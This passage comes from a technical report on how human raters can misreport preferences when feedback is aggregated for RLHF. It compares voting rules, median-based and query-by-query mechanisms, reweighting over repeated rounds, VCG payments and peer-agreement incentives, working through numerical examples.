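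Some of the movement was not strategic. A significant fraction of people voted for the leader when their favourite was in second place, which could only lower their expected payment. Fairstein, Lauz and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Strategic Voting Behavior with Poll Information*, analysed a larger release of the data, with 595 people. They describe about 10–15% as always sincere, about 40% as compromising when their favourite was last, and about 50% as doing this and also following the leader. If raters behave in the same way, a small early lead could grow simply because the developer displayed it.

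In a second game, groups of three, five or seven people could see one another's votes and change their own until nobody wanted to switch. People switched in about 60% of the cases where switching would have paid more if the game had ended immediately, and kept their vote in over 90% of the cases where that was best. Most groups settled within a few rounds. Where the sincere plurality winner differed from the Condorcet winner, the groups chose the Condorcet winner more often, so misreporting sometimes produced a more widely acceptable result.

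### Using a first vote to pool knowledge

In those games, each person knew exactly what every result was worth to them, so they could learn only about other people's votes from the poll. Raters are often unsure of facts that bear on what they want. Han, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2025) study that situation in *The Art of Two-Round Voting*. People vote twice between two options. The first vote is only a poll, and everyone sees the totals before the second vote, which decides the result.

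Suppose 100 raters must decide whether a chatbot should refuse a certain type of request. They all want it to refuse if the requests are usually harmful and to help if they are usually harmless. Each rater sees a few examples. 80% of raters find the requests alarming if they are usually harmful, and 60% do if they are usually harmless.

If the raters vote once and follow their impressions, refusal will almost certainly win in both cases. A strategic rater would also consider that one vote matters only if the others are almost evenly split, which is much more likely when the requests are harmless. But if everyone reasons this way and votes to help, the result does not depend on what they saw. The raters would need to coordinate on some mixture of votes, which is difficult when each rater decides alone.

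If a poll comes first, all the raters can report their honest impressions and then see the total. If harmful and harmless requests seemed equally likely beforehand, 71 or more votes for refusal point to harmful requests, and fewer point to harmless ones. This test is wrong less than 2% of the time, whether the requests are harmful or harmless. In the second vote, the raters can all choose what they now think is right.

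Han and colleagues prove a general version for large groups. If no coalition of voters can gain appreciably by changing its votes together, the process almost certainly reaches the decision that a majority would want if it knew the facts. This holds even if some voters favour one option whatever the facts are, provided that neither option's committed supporters are a majority.

But the committed participants have a reason to mislead the others. Someone who always wants refusal should vote for it in the poll even if the examples looked harmless. Open-minded participants can allow for this only if they know how large each camp is. In one of the paper's examples, 20 people vote on a policy. Five always favour it, six always oppose it and nine are open-minded. The open-minded participants should support the policy if it gets at least 11 votes in the poll. If two of the nine were secretly committed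 to the policy, it would get 11.2 votes on average even when it was a mistake.

The experiments supporting this method used language models as voters. The agents had impressions as misleading as those in the refusal example and exact information about the odds. Groups of 40 DeepSeek R1 agents reached the right decision in 56% of single votes and 88% of two-round votes, while GPT-4o agents showed no improvement, at 50% and 48%. This is some evidence that the method depends on voters who can reason from the poll, but it does not show whether human raters would do so.

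Interim results are therefore more useful when participants disagree about facts than when they disagree about values. A developer could ask raters whether a response is accurate, share the totals and ask again, while keeping totals on tone or political balance hidden until the last answer is in. With three or more options, the theorem no longer applies, and people can use a visible ranking to decide which rival to rank insincerely low or which favourite to abandon. Hiding results doesn't fully prevent this, because an organised group can poll its own members.

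### Designs compared

The evidence column refers to human voters unless it mentions language models.

| Design | Main misreport | Knowledge needed | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single choice, most votes wins | Compromising | Which options lead | Strong: elections, laboratory games and simulations |
| Single choice, two-round runoff | Compromising, occasionally pushover | Who will reach the second round and who would win it | Strong for compromising, from elections and laboratory games; mostly theory for pushover |
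| Approval, most approvals wins | Moving the line between approved and unapproved options | The two leading options | Moderate: laboratory games and simulations |
| Approval with runoff between the top two | Approving near-copies and withholding approval from a rival | Which options share supporters | Weak: proofs and examples |
| Ranking, instant runoff | Compromising or pushover | The likely order of elimination | Moderate: extensive simulations, few laboratory games |
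| Ranking, Borda count | Burying | The strongest rival | Moderate: proofs and simulations, little on behaviour |
| Ranking, elimination by Borda score | Burying combined with pushover | Nearly exact vote counts, in the example above | Weak: constructed examples |
| Scores, highest total wins | Extreme scores | The two leading options | Moderate: simulations, little on behaviour |
| Poll, then a binding vote between two options | Committed participants hiding their impressions in the poll | How many people are open to persuasion | Weak: a theorem and an experiment with language models |

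## Aggregation rules that make honest answers the best choice

A developer can get around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by asking questions on which preferences follow a simple pattern, or by breaking a decision into separate two-way choices. The rules below do this without payments. The evidence for them is mainly proofs and calculations with recorded choices, not observations of raters who knew the rule.

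### The median of one number

Suppose three people decide how cautious a chatbot should be with medical questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6. If the developer takes the mean, the result is 0.43, and the third person can raise it to 0.57, close to their ideal, by reporting 1.0. If the developer takes the median instead, the same report leaves the result at 0.5.

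The third person could move the median only by reporting less than 0.5, which would take it further from what they want. Likewise, the first person could only move it away from their ideal, by reporting more than 0.5. The second person already has their ideal. Nobody can gain by misreporting, and the same reasoning works for any other set of reports.

The median rule guarantees that honesty is the best choice only if preferences are single-peaked: each person has one ideal setting and likes other settings less the further they are from it. Someone who wants the chatbot either to answer medical questions fully or to refuse them, and who dislikes half-answers most, does not have single-peaked preferences. If their ideal is 0.9 and the others report 0.1 and 0.5, an honest report makes the median 0.5, the half-answer. Reporting 0.1 instead makes the median 0.1, which they prefer.

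The median is one of a family of strategyproof rules that Hervé Moulin identified in 1980. As *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals* (2019) explains, the others add "phantom voters", which are reports that the organisers fix in advance. With two phantoms at 1, the five reports in the example are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6, 1 and 1, so the median is 0.6, the most cautious of the real reports. A developer can therefore build in a preference for caution without giving anyone a reason to misreport.

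### Several numbers at once

If a panel sets several unrelated numbers, taking the median of each is still strategyproof under a similar condition on preferences. The results are fairly close to the best compromise. With two numbers and an odd number of people, n, the total distance between the result and everyone's ideals is at most √2 × √(n² + 1) / (n + 1) times the smallest possible, according to *Optimality of the coordinate-wise median mechanism for strategyproof facility location in two dimensions* (2020). This bound is about 1.12 for three people and never exceeds 1.42.

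The geometric median is the point that minimises the total distance to people's answers, and engineers use it to limit the influence of bad data in machine learning. Despite its name, it does not share the ordinary median's guarantee that honest answers are the best choice. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui, 2021) shows that it is not even approximately strategyproof in general, but that in a large enough pool, a person's gain from misreporting is limited by a factor that depends on how opinions are spread.

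Separate medians also run into trouble when the numbers have to add up, as they would if a panel divided 100% of the weight among several principles. The obvious remedy is to take the medians and rescale them. *A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (2025), a study of how a blockchain community divides grants, gives an example in which this is not strategyproof:

| | Project 1 | Project 2 | Project 3 |
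|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's ideal | 57% | 24% | 19% |
| Voter 2's ideal | 39% | 48% | 13% |
| Voter 3's ideal (rounded) | 44% | 9% | 48% |
| Median | 44% | 24% | 19% |
| Median after rescaling | 50.6% | 27.6% | 21.8% |

Voter 1 can do better by reporting 66.8%, 18.5% and 14.7%. The medians become 44%, 18.5% and 14.7%, and rescaling turns them into 57%, 24% and 19%, exactly what voter 1 wanted. Some rules avoid this problem by moving the phantom voters until the medians add up to 100%, so no rescaling is needed. Adding a quorum to a median rule can also break the guarantee that honest answers are the best choice.

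A rule that isn't strategyproof may still work fairly well. *Truthful Aggregation of Budget Proposals with Proportionality Guarantees* (2022) describes a laboratory experiment by Puppe and Rollmann in which participants often reported sincerely under a rescaled median. When the rule averaged their reports instead, participants gave more extreme ones.

The strategyproof rules depend on an assumption about how people compare divisions other than their ideal, as *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) points out. If someone's ideal is 50%, 30% and 20%, the divisions 40/40/20 and 50/20/30 are equally far from it when the differences are added up, but that person may still clearly prefer one of them.

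### The Pessimistic Median of MLEs

Kleine Buening and colleagues apply the median to RLHF, using the model of features and weights described earlier. The MLE, or maximum likelihood estimate, is the set of weights that makes a rater's observed choices most probable. The algorithm has five steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights separately from that rater's comparisons.
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the comparisons do not rule out.
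3. Pick one set of weights from each rater's range and take the median for each feature. Do this for every possible combination of picks.
4. For each policy the model could follow, calculate its value under every set of medians from step 3, and keep the lowest.
5. Choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

Steps 2 to 4 make the method cautious about features with little data. With unlimited data, the ranges shrink to points, and the method chooses the best policy for the median weights.

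Suppose three raters give brevity weights of 2, 1 and −1, and politeness weights of −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The medians are 1 and 0.5. If the developer can set each feature anywhere between a minimum and a maximum, the best policy under these medians sets both to the maximum. The first rater, who dislikes politeness, might claim a weight of −10. That would lower the average politeness weight from 0.33 to −2.83, and a rule that used averages would then set politeness to its minimum. The median would stay at 0.5, so the policy would not change.

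Only the sign of each median matters here. If a rater likes a feature and its median is positive, the rater already has what they want. If the median is negative, no positive report from that rater can change its sign, and a negative report could only lower the median.

### How much a rater could still gain

With limited data, an estimate can have the wrong sign, so a rater might gain by exaggerating to make their wishes unmistakable. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

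gain from misreporting ≤ constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

Here d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of comparisons each rater makes. The factor κ is large when a rater's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies the model might adopt. It depends on which pairs the developer shows, not on the answers, so the developer can reduce it by choosing pairs that vary every feature.

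The bound falls slowly as each person makes more comparisons. In the Community Alignment data, 2,387 people made an average of 57 comparisons each, and Wojtowicz and colleagues described the responses with 15 features. With δ at 5%, the square-root term in the bound is 0.67. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 2,600 comparisons per person. The constant also grows quickly with the strength of preferences. It includes a factor of about 22 if a response can be worth at most 3 to a rater, and about 150 if it can be worth at most 5. The theorem therefore guarantees very little for a dataset of this size, although the actual gains from misreporting could be much smaller than the bound.

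The misreports that remain may also do little damage, because a rater who exaggerates a weight without changing its sign cannot weaken the guarantee on overall welfare.

### What the median gives up

The welfare guarantee limits how far the chosen policy can fall short of the best one for the average rater:

shortfall ≤ constant × √(d × log(k/δ) / k) + constant × k × κ* × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

The factor κ* is like κ but concerns only the best policy. The first term accounts for the difference between the median and the average, and the second accounts for estimation errors. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. Doubling the number of raters without increasing the second term takes roughly four times as many comparisons from each rater, or eight times as many in total.

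The first term is too optimistic. The proof treats the median weight as approaching the average weight in a large pool, which holds if opinions are spread evenly around the average but can fail if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of raters give a feature a weight of −0.1 and 40% give it a weight of 1, and the model can set the feature anywhere from −1 to 1. The average weight is 0.34, so the best setting is 1, which is worth 0.34 to the average rater. The median weight is −0.1, so the method chooses −1, which is worth −0.34. Recruiting more raters with the same split of views would not reduce this loss.

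As in the earlier Pell Grant example, preventing exaggeration comes at the expense of a minority with a strong need.

### When features depend on one another

The guarantee against misreporting assumes that the developer can set each feature independently. This assumption fails when features conflict. For example, a chatbot cannot make the same answer both as brief as possible and as detailed as possible.

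Suppose the model must choose between a brief style and a detailed one, and three raters value them as follows:

| | Brief | Detailed |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Median | 3 | 2 |

The developer picks the brief style. If rater 1 claims to place no value on brevity, the median for brevity falls to 1, and the developer picks the detailed style. Rater 1 gains a point, but the total value to all three raters falls from 9 to 7. When two features compete, the size of each median matters as well as its sign, and a rater near the middle can change that size.

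Ordinary RLHF has a similar effect even without competing features, because it penalises the model for moving away from its starting point. The model therefore moves further on features with larger weights. If three raters give brevity weights of 1, 2 and 5, the middle rater can claim 5 and raise the median from 2 to 5, which makes the model change more on brevity. A developer who wants the guarantee would have to find features that do not conflict and move the model as far as possible on each.

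The method also assumes that weighted features describe people's preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, call this a simplifying assumption and argue that it is more realistic when the voters are a few written principles than when they are many human raters. That is reasonable, since a principle such as "be less toxic" is closer to a single direction of change than a person's whole taste in answers.

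### Impact space and menus

Wojtowicz and colleagues keep the weighted features but let the features conflict. They treat the finished model's job as a series of queries, each a choice between two responses, and summarise everything the model does in a list of numbers called its impact:

impact = average over queries of [feature difference × (chance of choosing the first response − ½)]

Suppose there are two equally common queries. In the first, response A is 2 units briefer and 1 unit less polite than response B. In the second, response A is 2 units more polite than response B and equally brief. A model that chooses response A 90% of the time for the first query and 60% of the time for the second has an impact of 0.4 on brevity and −0.1 on politeness. Compared with a model that tosses a coin, it leaves somebody who cares only about brevity, with a weight of 1, better off by 0.4, and somebody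 who cares only about politeness, with the same weight, worse off by 0.1.

Impact space is the set of possible impacts. It is useful because each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the impact, whereas welfare depends on a model's internal parameters in a complicated way. Any blend of two possible impacts is also possible.

Within this space, a rule is strategyproof exactly when it gives each participant their favourite item from a menu that depends only on the other participants' reports.

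The same test explains the first example. When the other two people report 0.2 and 0.5, the median lets the third person reach any setting from 0.2 to 0.5. A sincere report of 0.6 gets 0.5, the best of these. The mean lets the third person reach any setting from 0.23 to 0.57, but a sincere report gets only 0.43.

### Voting query by query

One way to satisfy the menu condition is to hold a separate vote on each query. The rule uses each person's weights to determine which of the two responses they prefer, and ignores how strongly they prefer it. It can then choose by majority vote, or choose each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes. The rule only needs to ensure that an extra vote for a response never makes that response less likely to be chosen, and that a unanimous choice always wins.

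A person's welfare is the sum of what they get from all the queries, and their vote on one query affects only that query's result. They therefore do best by voting sincerely on each. The burying attack described earlier worked because a reward model gives each response a single score, so a vote on one comparison can change other comparisons involving the same response. With separate votes, a lie about A and C would change only the choice between A and C.

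The developer cannot hold a vote on every future prompt, so it calculates the votes from each person's estimated weights. This requires a good idea of which prompts the model will face, and weights that match each person's preferences. If someone's real preferences do not follow a weighted sum, no set of weights reproduces all their sincere votes, and they might gain by reporting weights that produce the votes they want on the prompts they care about most.

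On the chatbot data, weights fitted to each person predicted 74.5% of that person's choices not used in the fitting. Some of the errors are probably due to people choosing inconsistently. Adding squared terms to the features raised the figure to 77.3% but made the predicted probabilities less accurate overall, so there is no clear evidence that a more complex formula would fix the remaining errors.

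### Random dictatorship in a single model

If the model chooses each response with a probability equal to its share of the votes, the average effect is the same as under random dictatorship, the lottery over raters described earlier. For example, if 75 of 100 people want blunt advice on some query, the model gives it 75% of the time.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that one model can match the lottery's impact, and therefore each person's expected welfare under it, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes. The developer therefore does not need to run the lottery or train a model for each person. The developer must still fix each person's chance of selection before seeing any reports. Giving more weight to raters whose answers looked reliable would let their reports affect their influence, and the proof would no longer apply.

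The drawback is the loss of welfare reported earlier, which was 26% for chatbot responses. Wojtowicz and colleagues attribute the limited losses to the absence of minorities with strong preferences opposed by majorities with weak ones. They also find that people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences about kidneys and food donations, but disagreed on it for trolley problems and chatbots. That does not explain why the loss was higher for food donations than for chatbots, though the food data came from only 19 people. The loss for trolley problems, the highest of the four, is also uncertain because the fitted weights correctly predicted only 60.1% of people's other choices, compared with 50% for guessing. Such errors probably make people look more divided than they are, which would inflate the loss.

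The distribution of welfare matters as well as the average. On the chatbot data, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest total welfare each left some people worse off than a coin toss would have. When choices were nearly deterministic, random dictatorship spread welfare most evenly of the three. Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe a method that guarantees everyone a minimum level of welfare by giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below it. This protects people who report truthfully, but it also rewards anyone who overstates how badly off they would be. One version protects the worst-off person as far as possible. MaxMin-RLHF has the same aim, and an earlier example showed how a rater can exploit it.

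### Why this does not contradict the worst-case bound

The earlier result that a strategyproof method can guarantee no more than 1/k of the best welfare comes from a single prompt with many competing responses. Query-by-query voting avoids that situation by allowing only two responses at a time, but it also has a bad worst case.

Suppose ten raters face one query. Nine prefer response x by 1 point each, and one prefers response y by 10. Always choosing y is best and gives a total 0.5 points above the expected total from a coin toss. Random dictatorship chooses y only 10% of the time, so its expected total is 0.4 points below that of a coin toss. A majority vote always chooses x, which gives a total 0.5 points below. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare.

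So neither result shows that the loss from strategyproofness is always small. The 26% loss is an estimate for one group of people and one way of describing responses. The loss is likely to be larger where a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose.

### A median score followed by a majority vote

These guarantees apply when the rule's output is the final result. Suppose instead that five raters score three responses from 0 to 10, and the two responses with the highest median scores go to a second stage, where the same raters choose between them by majority vote.

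| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| Rater 2 | 8 | 9 | 5 |
| Rater 3 | 7 | 8 | 5 |
| Rater 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Rater 5 | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Median | 8 | 7 | 5 |

A and B reach the final, and B wins by 3 votes to 2. If rater 1 scores B at 0 instead of 7, B's median falls to 4 and C replaces it in the final. A, rater 1's favourite, then beats C by 4 votes to 1.

A score of 4 would have had the same effect, so a developer who looked only for zeros could miss the misreport. Raters 2 and 3 could make B win again by both scoring C at 0, but then three of the five score sheets would be false.

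On its own, the median is strategyproof for a rater who wants B's score to be as close as possible to their own opinion of B, and a majority vote between two options is strategyproof when no other stage follows it. But rater 1 cares about which response wins, and about B's score only because it decides which responses reach the final vote. The earlier panel with two majority votes in a row and the median with rescaling failed for the same reason.

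Removing the second stage would not make this process strategyproof. If the option with the highest median won outright, A would win, but rater 2, who prefers B, could force a tie by scoring A at 0.

### Analyse the whole chain, or let one stage decide

A developer therefore has to treat the whole process, from the first report to the final result, as one rule and apply the menu test to it. In the example, rater 1 can make either A or B win by changing their scores. They prefer A, but their honest scores make B win, so the process fails the test.

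For a small panel, a computer can run this test exhaustively. With whole-number scores from 0 to 10, each rater has 1,331 possible score sheets, so the five raters have 6,655 in total. The developer can try each sheet while holding the other raters' scores fixed, assume sincere votes in the final, and record the most that any rater gains. Repeating this for many plausible sets of preferences would show how often a rater could gain by misreporting.

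The chain continues after the developer combines the reports. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a policy with those properties. Kleine Buening and colleagues address this in their median method by measuring a rater's gain from the finished policy, so the method's guarantee covers the training step. The guarantee would not cover a later vote on whether to replace the old model with the new one. A rater who liked the old model could report weights that made the new one unpopular.

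Some later steps keep honest answers the best choice. For example, if a panel's median sets one number and the developer then caps it at a fixed limit, nobody gains a reason to misreport, because the cap works like a set of phantom voters.

The alternative is to let participants' reports affect only one stage. In the example, the developer could pick two of the three responses at random and hold a single majority vote between them. This is strategyproof, because no rater can influence the draw. B would win if it were drawn, which happens two times in three, and otherwise A would win. However, the draw can leave out the response that a majority prefers to each of the others.

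The incentive would also disappear if staff chose the two finalists without looking at the raters' scores, but staff would then make much of the decision. Using one panel to score the responses and another to vote would not remove the incentive, because members of the first panel who cared about the result would still have a reason to mark down whichever response they expected the second panel to prefer to their favourite.

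## Payments and changing weights over repeated rounds

A developer who questions the same raters repeatedly can check their earlier answers and give more weight to raters who did well. The developer can also make raters' pay depend on what they report. Either approach can make honesty worthwhile where a single unpaid vote could not. But it also gives raters a new reason to misreport, because each answer now affects their later influence or income.

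### Raters who want influence

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) models strategic raters over repeated rounds. In each round, raters report the probability that one response is better than another. The developer trains the model on a weighted average of the reports, later learns which response was better, and adjusts each rater's weight for the next round. Each rater wants to maximize their own total weight over all rounds.

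In the 2024 model, the developer learns which response was better from its customers' experience. The follow-up paper, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026), uses facts the developer can check after a delay, such as whether a road was congested.

A poorly designed rule for adjusting weights can reward lying. In an example from the 2026 paper, raters get a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the truth, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A rater who thinks a response has a 60% chance of being right can expect a weight of 0.3 for reporting 0.6, but 0.6 for reporting 0.8.

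### Two rounds of a weight update

Hao and Duan instead multiply each weight by a factor that falls with the squared error:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α sets how quickly weights change. Suppose α is 0.4 and a rater believes A has an 80% chance of being better than B. Reporting 0.8 multiplies the rater's weight by 0.936 on average, while reporting 1 multiplies it by 0.92 and reporting 0.5 by 0.9. No other report gives a higher average multiplier than the rater's true belief.

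The table shows three raters who judge one pair per round and report the chance that A is better. A turns out to be better in round 1, and B in round 2.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in round 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Report in round 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.567 |
| Weight in round 2 | 0.996 | 0.936 | 0.744 | |
| Report in round 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.444 |
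| Weight in round 3 | 0.980 | 0.842 | 0.598 | |

All the weights fall, but only their relative sizes matter. Rater 1's share rises from 33% to 40%.

### How regret grows

In Hao and Duan's model, regret is the total squared error of the weighted average minus that of the best single rater, whom the developer can identify only afterwards. Earlier, "regret" meant the gain from misreporting. In the example, the weighted average has a total squared error of 0.385 and rater 1 has 0.05, so the regret is 0.335. With equal weights in both rounds, the regret would have been 0.356.

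If regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the developer never learns whom to trust. Suppose one of five raters is always certain and always right, and the other four always report 0.5. A simple average is then wrong by 0.4 in every round, which adds 0.16 to the regret each time. Under the weight update, total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, T, so the average regret per round shrinks toward zero. Hao and Duan prove that with N raters, total regret never exceeds 3 × √(T × ln N / 2) when α is (2/3) × √(2 × ln N / T).

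| Rounds | Regret with a simple average | Regret with the weight update | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 6.6 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 160 | 21 | 85 |
| 10,000 | 1,600 | 68 | 269 |

The proven limit on regret is of little use over the length of a normal contract. With five raters and 14 rounds (the number of batches Meta collected for Llama 2), the limit is about 10, while a simple average in this example would have a regret of only 2.2.

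### Why other weighting methods fail

Crowdsourcing platforms often use expectation–maximisation (EM) to estimate raters' reliability without knowing the right answers. EM estimates the answers from the reports, scores the raters against those estimates, and repeats. If one rater is always right and all the others are always wrong in the same way, EM can choose the majority's answer in every round, so its regret grows linearly with the number of rounds.

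EM also rewards conformity. Suppose four of five raters choose A, and EM starts by assuming that each rater is right 70% of the time. If the fifth rater also chooses A, EM estimates a 98.6% chance that this rater is right. If the fifth chooses B, the estimate is 7.3%, even if B is correct.

Hedge, another standard method, shrinks weights exponentially as errors accumulate. Hao and Duan prove that it rewards exaggeration, but the effect can be very small. With five raters, 20 rounds and α set by their formula, a rater who judges one pair per round and whose true belief is 80% would do best to report about 83%. If each round contains many pairs, the exaggeration almost disappears.

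The 2026 paper also covers a developer who can ask only one rater per round. Its mixed selection mechanism picks a rater at random, with probability proportional to the weights, and updates only that rater's weight. A minimum weight ensures that every rater can still be picked. Regret again grows with the square root of the number of rounds, but learning is slower. In simulations with five raters, the most accurate rater's selection probability was over 90% after 500 rounds when all five reported each round, and nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds when only one did.

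### The fine-tuning experiments

The 2024 paper tested the weight update on a summarisation task in which both the preferences and the right answers were randomly generated. For the 2026 paper, Hao and Duan fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to report whether radio channels were busy or idle. The "raters" were radio receivers of varying quality, and the model trained on 20,000 examples in each of 20 rounds. The weight update had the highest win rate of the methods tested, including a weighted voting scheme published in 2025. EM and Hedge eventually made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning.

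These experiments are weak evidence about people, because no human chose whether to lie. The win rate counts cases where the fine-tuned model was right and the original was wrong, but leaves out new mistakes. Hedge's poor result is also surprising, because for small α it changes weights almost the same way as the winning method. If both used the same α, the gap probably comes from how the simulation made raters misreport, not from what they could have gained by misreporting.

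### Spending influence in the last round

The proof of truthfulness assumes that raters care only about their total weight. A rater who wants to change the model could instead answer honestly until their weight is high, then lie when it matters. In the two-round example, rater 1 has 40% of the weight in round 3. If that is the last round, reporting 1 instead of an honest 0.6 raises the average by 0.16 without reducing the rater's weight in any later round.

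A rater's influence also depends on their share of the total weight, not on the weight itself. Suppose two raters start with equal weights, α is 0.4, and one of them reports 40%. If the other rater's true belief is 80%, they would maximise their expected share by reporting about 76%. The gain from misreporting is tiny, but the guarantee therefore does not strictly cover raters who want influence over the average. Hao and Duan acknowledge that extending the proof to more general goals is difficult.

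### VCG payments

Payments can deal directly with people who care about the result. The best-known method is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, named after three economists. Everyone reports how much each option is worth to them, the option with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss they cause to others:

payment = best total the others could have had without this person − total the others get now

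Suppose three people share a chatbot and choose between a cautious version and a frank one. The table gives the value of each version in dollars.

| | Cautious | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 0 | 50 |
| Person 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Person 3 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

The frank version wins. Without person 1, the cautious version would have won. That version is worth $40 to the others, so person 1 pays $40 and is still $10 better off. The other two pay nothing because neither changed the result.

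If person 2 claims that the cautious version is worth $45, it wins by $55 to $50. Person 2 must then pay $40, because the others get a version worth $10 to them instead of one worth $50. The cautious version is worth only $30 to person 2, so the lie leaves them $10 worse off. In general, the payment makes each person's net benefit rise and fall with the group's total, so nobody acting alone can gain by distorting the choice.

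Two people can gain by acting together. If persons 2 and 3 both claim that the cautious version is worth $60, it wins by enough that neither of them changes the result alone, so neither pays anything. VCG is therefore a poor defence against the organised groups most likely to manipulate a process.

### Charging groups for a shared model

*Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to several groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as departments of a company. Each group reports its size and a whole reward model. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the groups' total value minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

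Without payments, a group that places some value on every response, but not the same value on all of them, can gain by understating the value of its least favourite response, whatever the other groups report. The trained model then produces that response less often.

Sun and colleagues add the training penalty to the VCG formula and prove that every group then does best by reporting its size and preferences honestly. An honest group is never worse off than if it had received nothing and paid nothing. The method requires an objective that adds up the groups' values, so it does not work for MaxMin-RLHF, which maximizes the value of the worst-off group.

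The researchers tested this with Llama 2 7B and two simulated groups, one that valued harmless answers and one that valued humour. They ran a second test on summaries. Without payments, a group gained by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group. With payments, honest reporting gave a group the best result in every setting. To save computation, the researchers chose among a limited set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report.

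The main practical difficulty is that each group's payment depends on the model the provider would have trained without that group, so ten groups would need ten extra training runs. Sun and colleagues suggest either using saved versions of the model from the main run, which takes little extra computation but loses the strict guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early, which keeps the guarantee but can require the provider to pay a group.

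*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a similar charge for individual raters, a cost for making other raters worse off, but concedes that most existing RLHF systems have nothing like it. Since raters expect to be paid, the developer could give everyone a fixed fee and subtract the charge. The fee would not affect a rater's incentives as long as it did not depend on that rater's own report.

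### Payments based on comparisons

Few people can put a dollar value on a chatbot's answers. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux et al., 2025) estimates each person's costs from pairwise comparisons and uses the estimates to calculate VCG payments. The paper applies this method to an electricity market in which households agree to change when they use power.

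Because of estimation errors, a person may still gain by misreporting, but the limit on that gain is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as many comparisons halve it. In a repeated version, the planner alternates between asking questions and using the answers, and total regret over T rounds grows as T^(2/3). Eight times as many rounds would halve the average regret per round.

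The method assumes that the planner knows how consistently people choose, because greater consistency looks like a stronger preference. This assumption is a serious problem for chatbot preferences, where raters vary widely in consistency and nobody can observe the dollar value of an answer.

### Paying for effort

VCG gives raters little reason to read carefully. In a large pool, one rater's answer hardly changes the result, so a careless rater pays almost nothing and still collects the fixed fee. *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan) therefore uses a principal–agent model, in which an employer cannot directly observe how hard a worker tries. Raters choose how much effort to put in and whether to report truthfully. One of the paper's requirements is that raters should not be able to settle into answering without information. Its proposed method,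 Acyclic Peer Agreement, had not yet been proved to meet the requirements.

A simpler approach is to mix in golden questions, whose answers the developer already knows, and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) conclude that these questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary questions. In their experiments, such questions revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks.

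When no answer is known to be correct, a developer can pay raters for agreeing with one another. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay each rater according to how many pairs they rank in the same order as a randomly chosen peer. Suppose one of two responses is more accurate, with even odds beforehand as to which, and each rater identifies it 70% of the time. An honest answer then matches a peer's honest answer 58% of the time, and a dishonest answer matches it 42% of the time.

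### When an honest minority loses

All these rewards for accuracy or agreement assume that the question has a correct answer. In the earlier example of 100 raters, 75 want blunt advice and 25 want gentle advice. If the developer pays a dollar for matching a random peer, raters in the minority can expect about 25 cents for honesty and 75 cents for lying, so the payment gives them a reason to misreport that they did not have before.

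Changing the weights has a similar effect. Suppose customers are divided in the same way, and the developer treats their choices as the right answers. Each rater reports their own preference with full confidence, and α is 0.1. After 50 rounds with many comparisons in each, the minority's share of the total weight falls from 25% to about 2%. A rater would keep the most weight by always reporting 0.75, which is a good forecast of what customers want but not anyone's own preference.

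Quality control can have the same effect without a formal mechanism. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) notes that developers must decide whether to remove a rater who gives too many unexpected answers. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) object that performance thresholds do not account for how the make-up of the rater pool shapes a model's norms. Checking whether each rater's own answers are consistent avoids penalising a minority with stable views, but it is not neutral either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing inconsistent raters changed many verdicts on harm.

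Chen and colleagues recognise that paying for agreement can make people hide minority views. They reply that the problem disappears when raters see noisy versions of the same underlying order, because an honest comparison is then more likely to match a peer's than to contradict it. This is a good answer for accuracy, but it does not apply when raters know they want different things.

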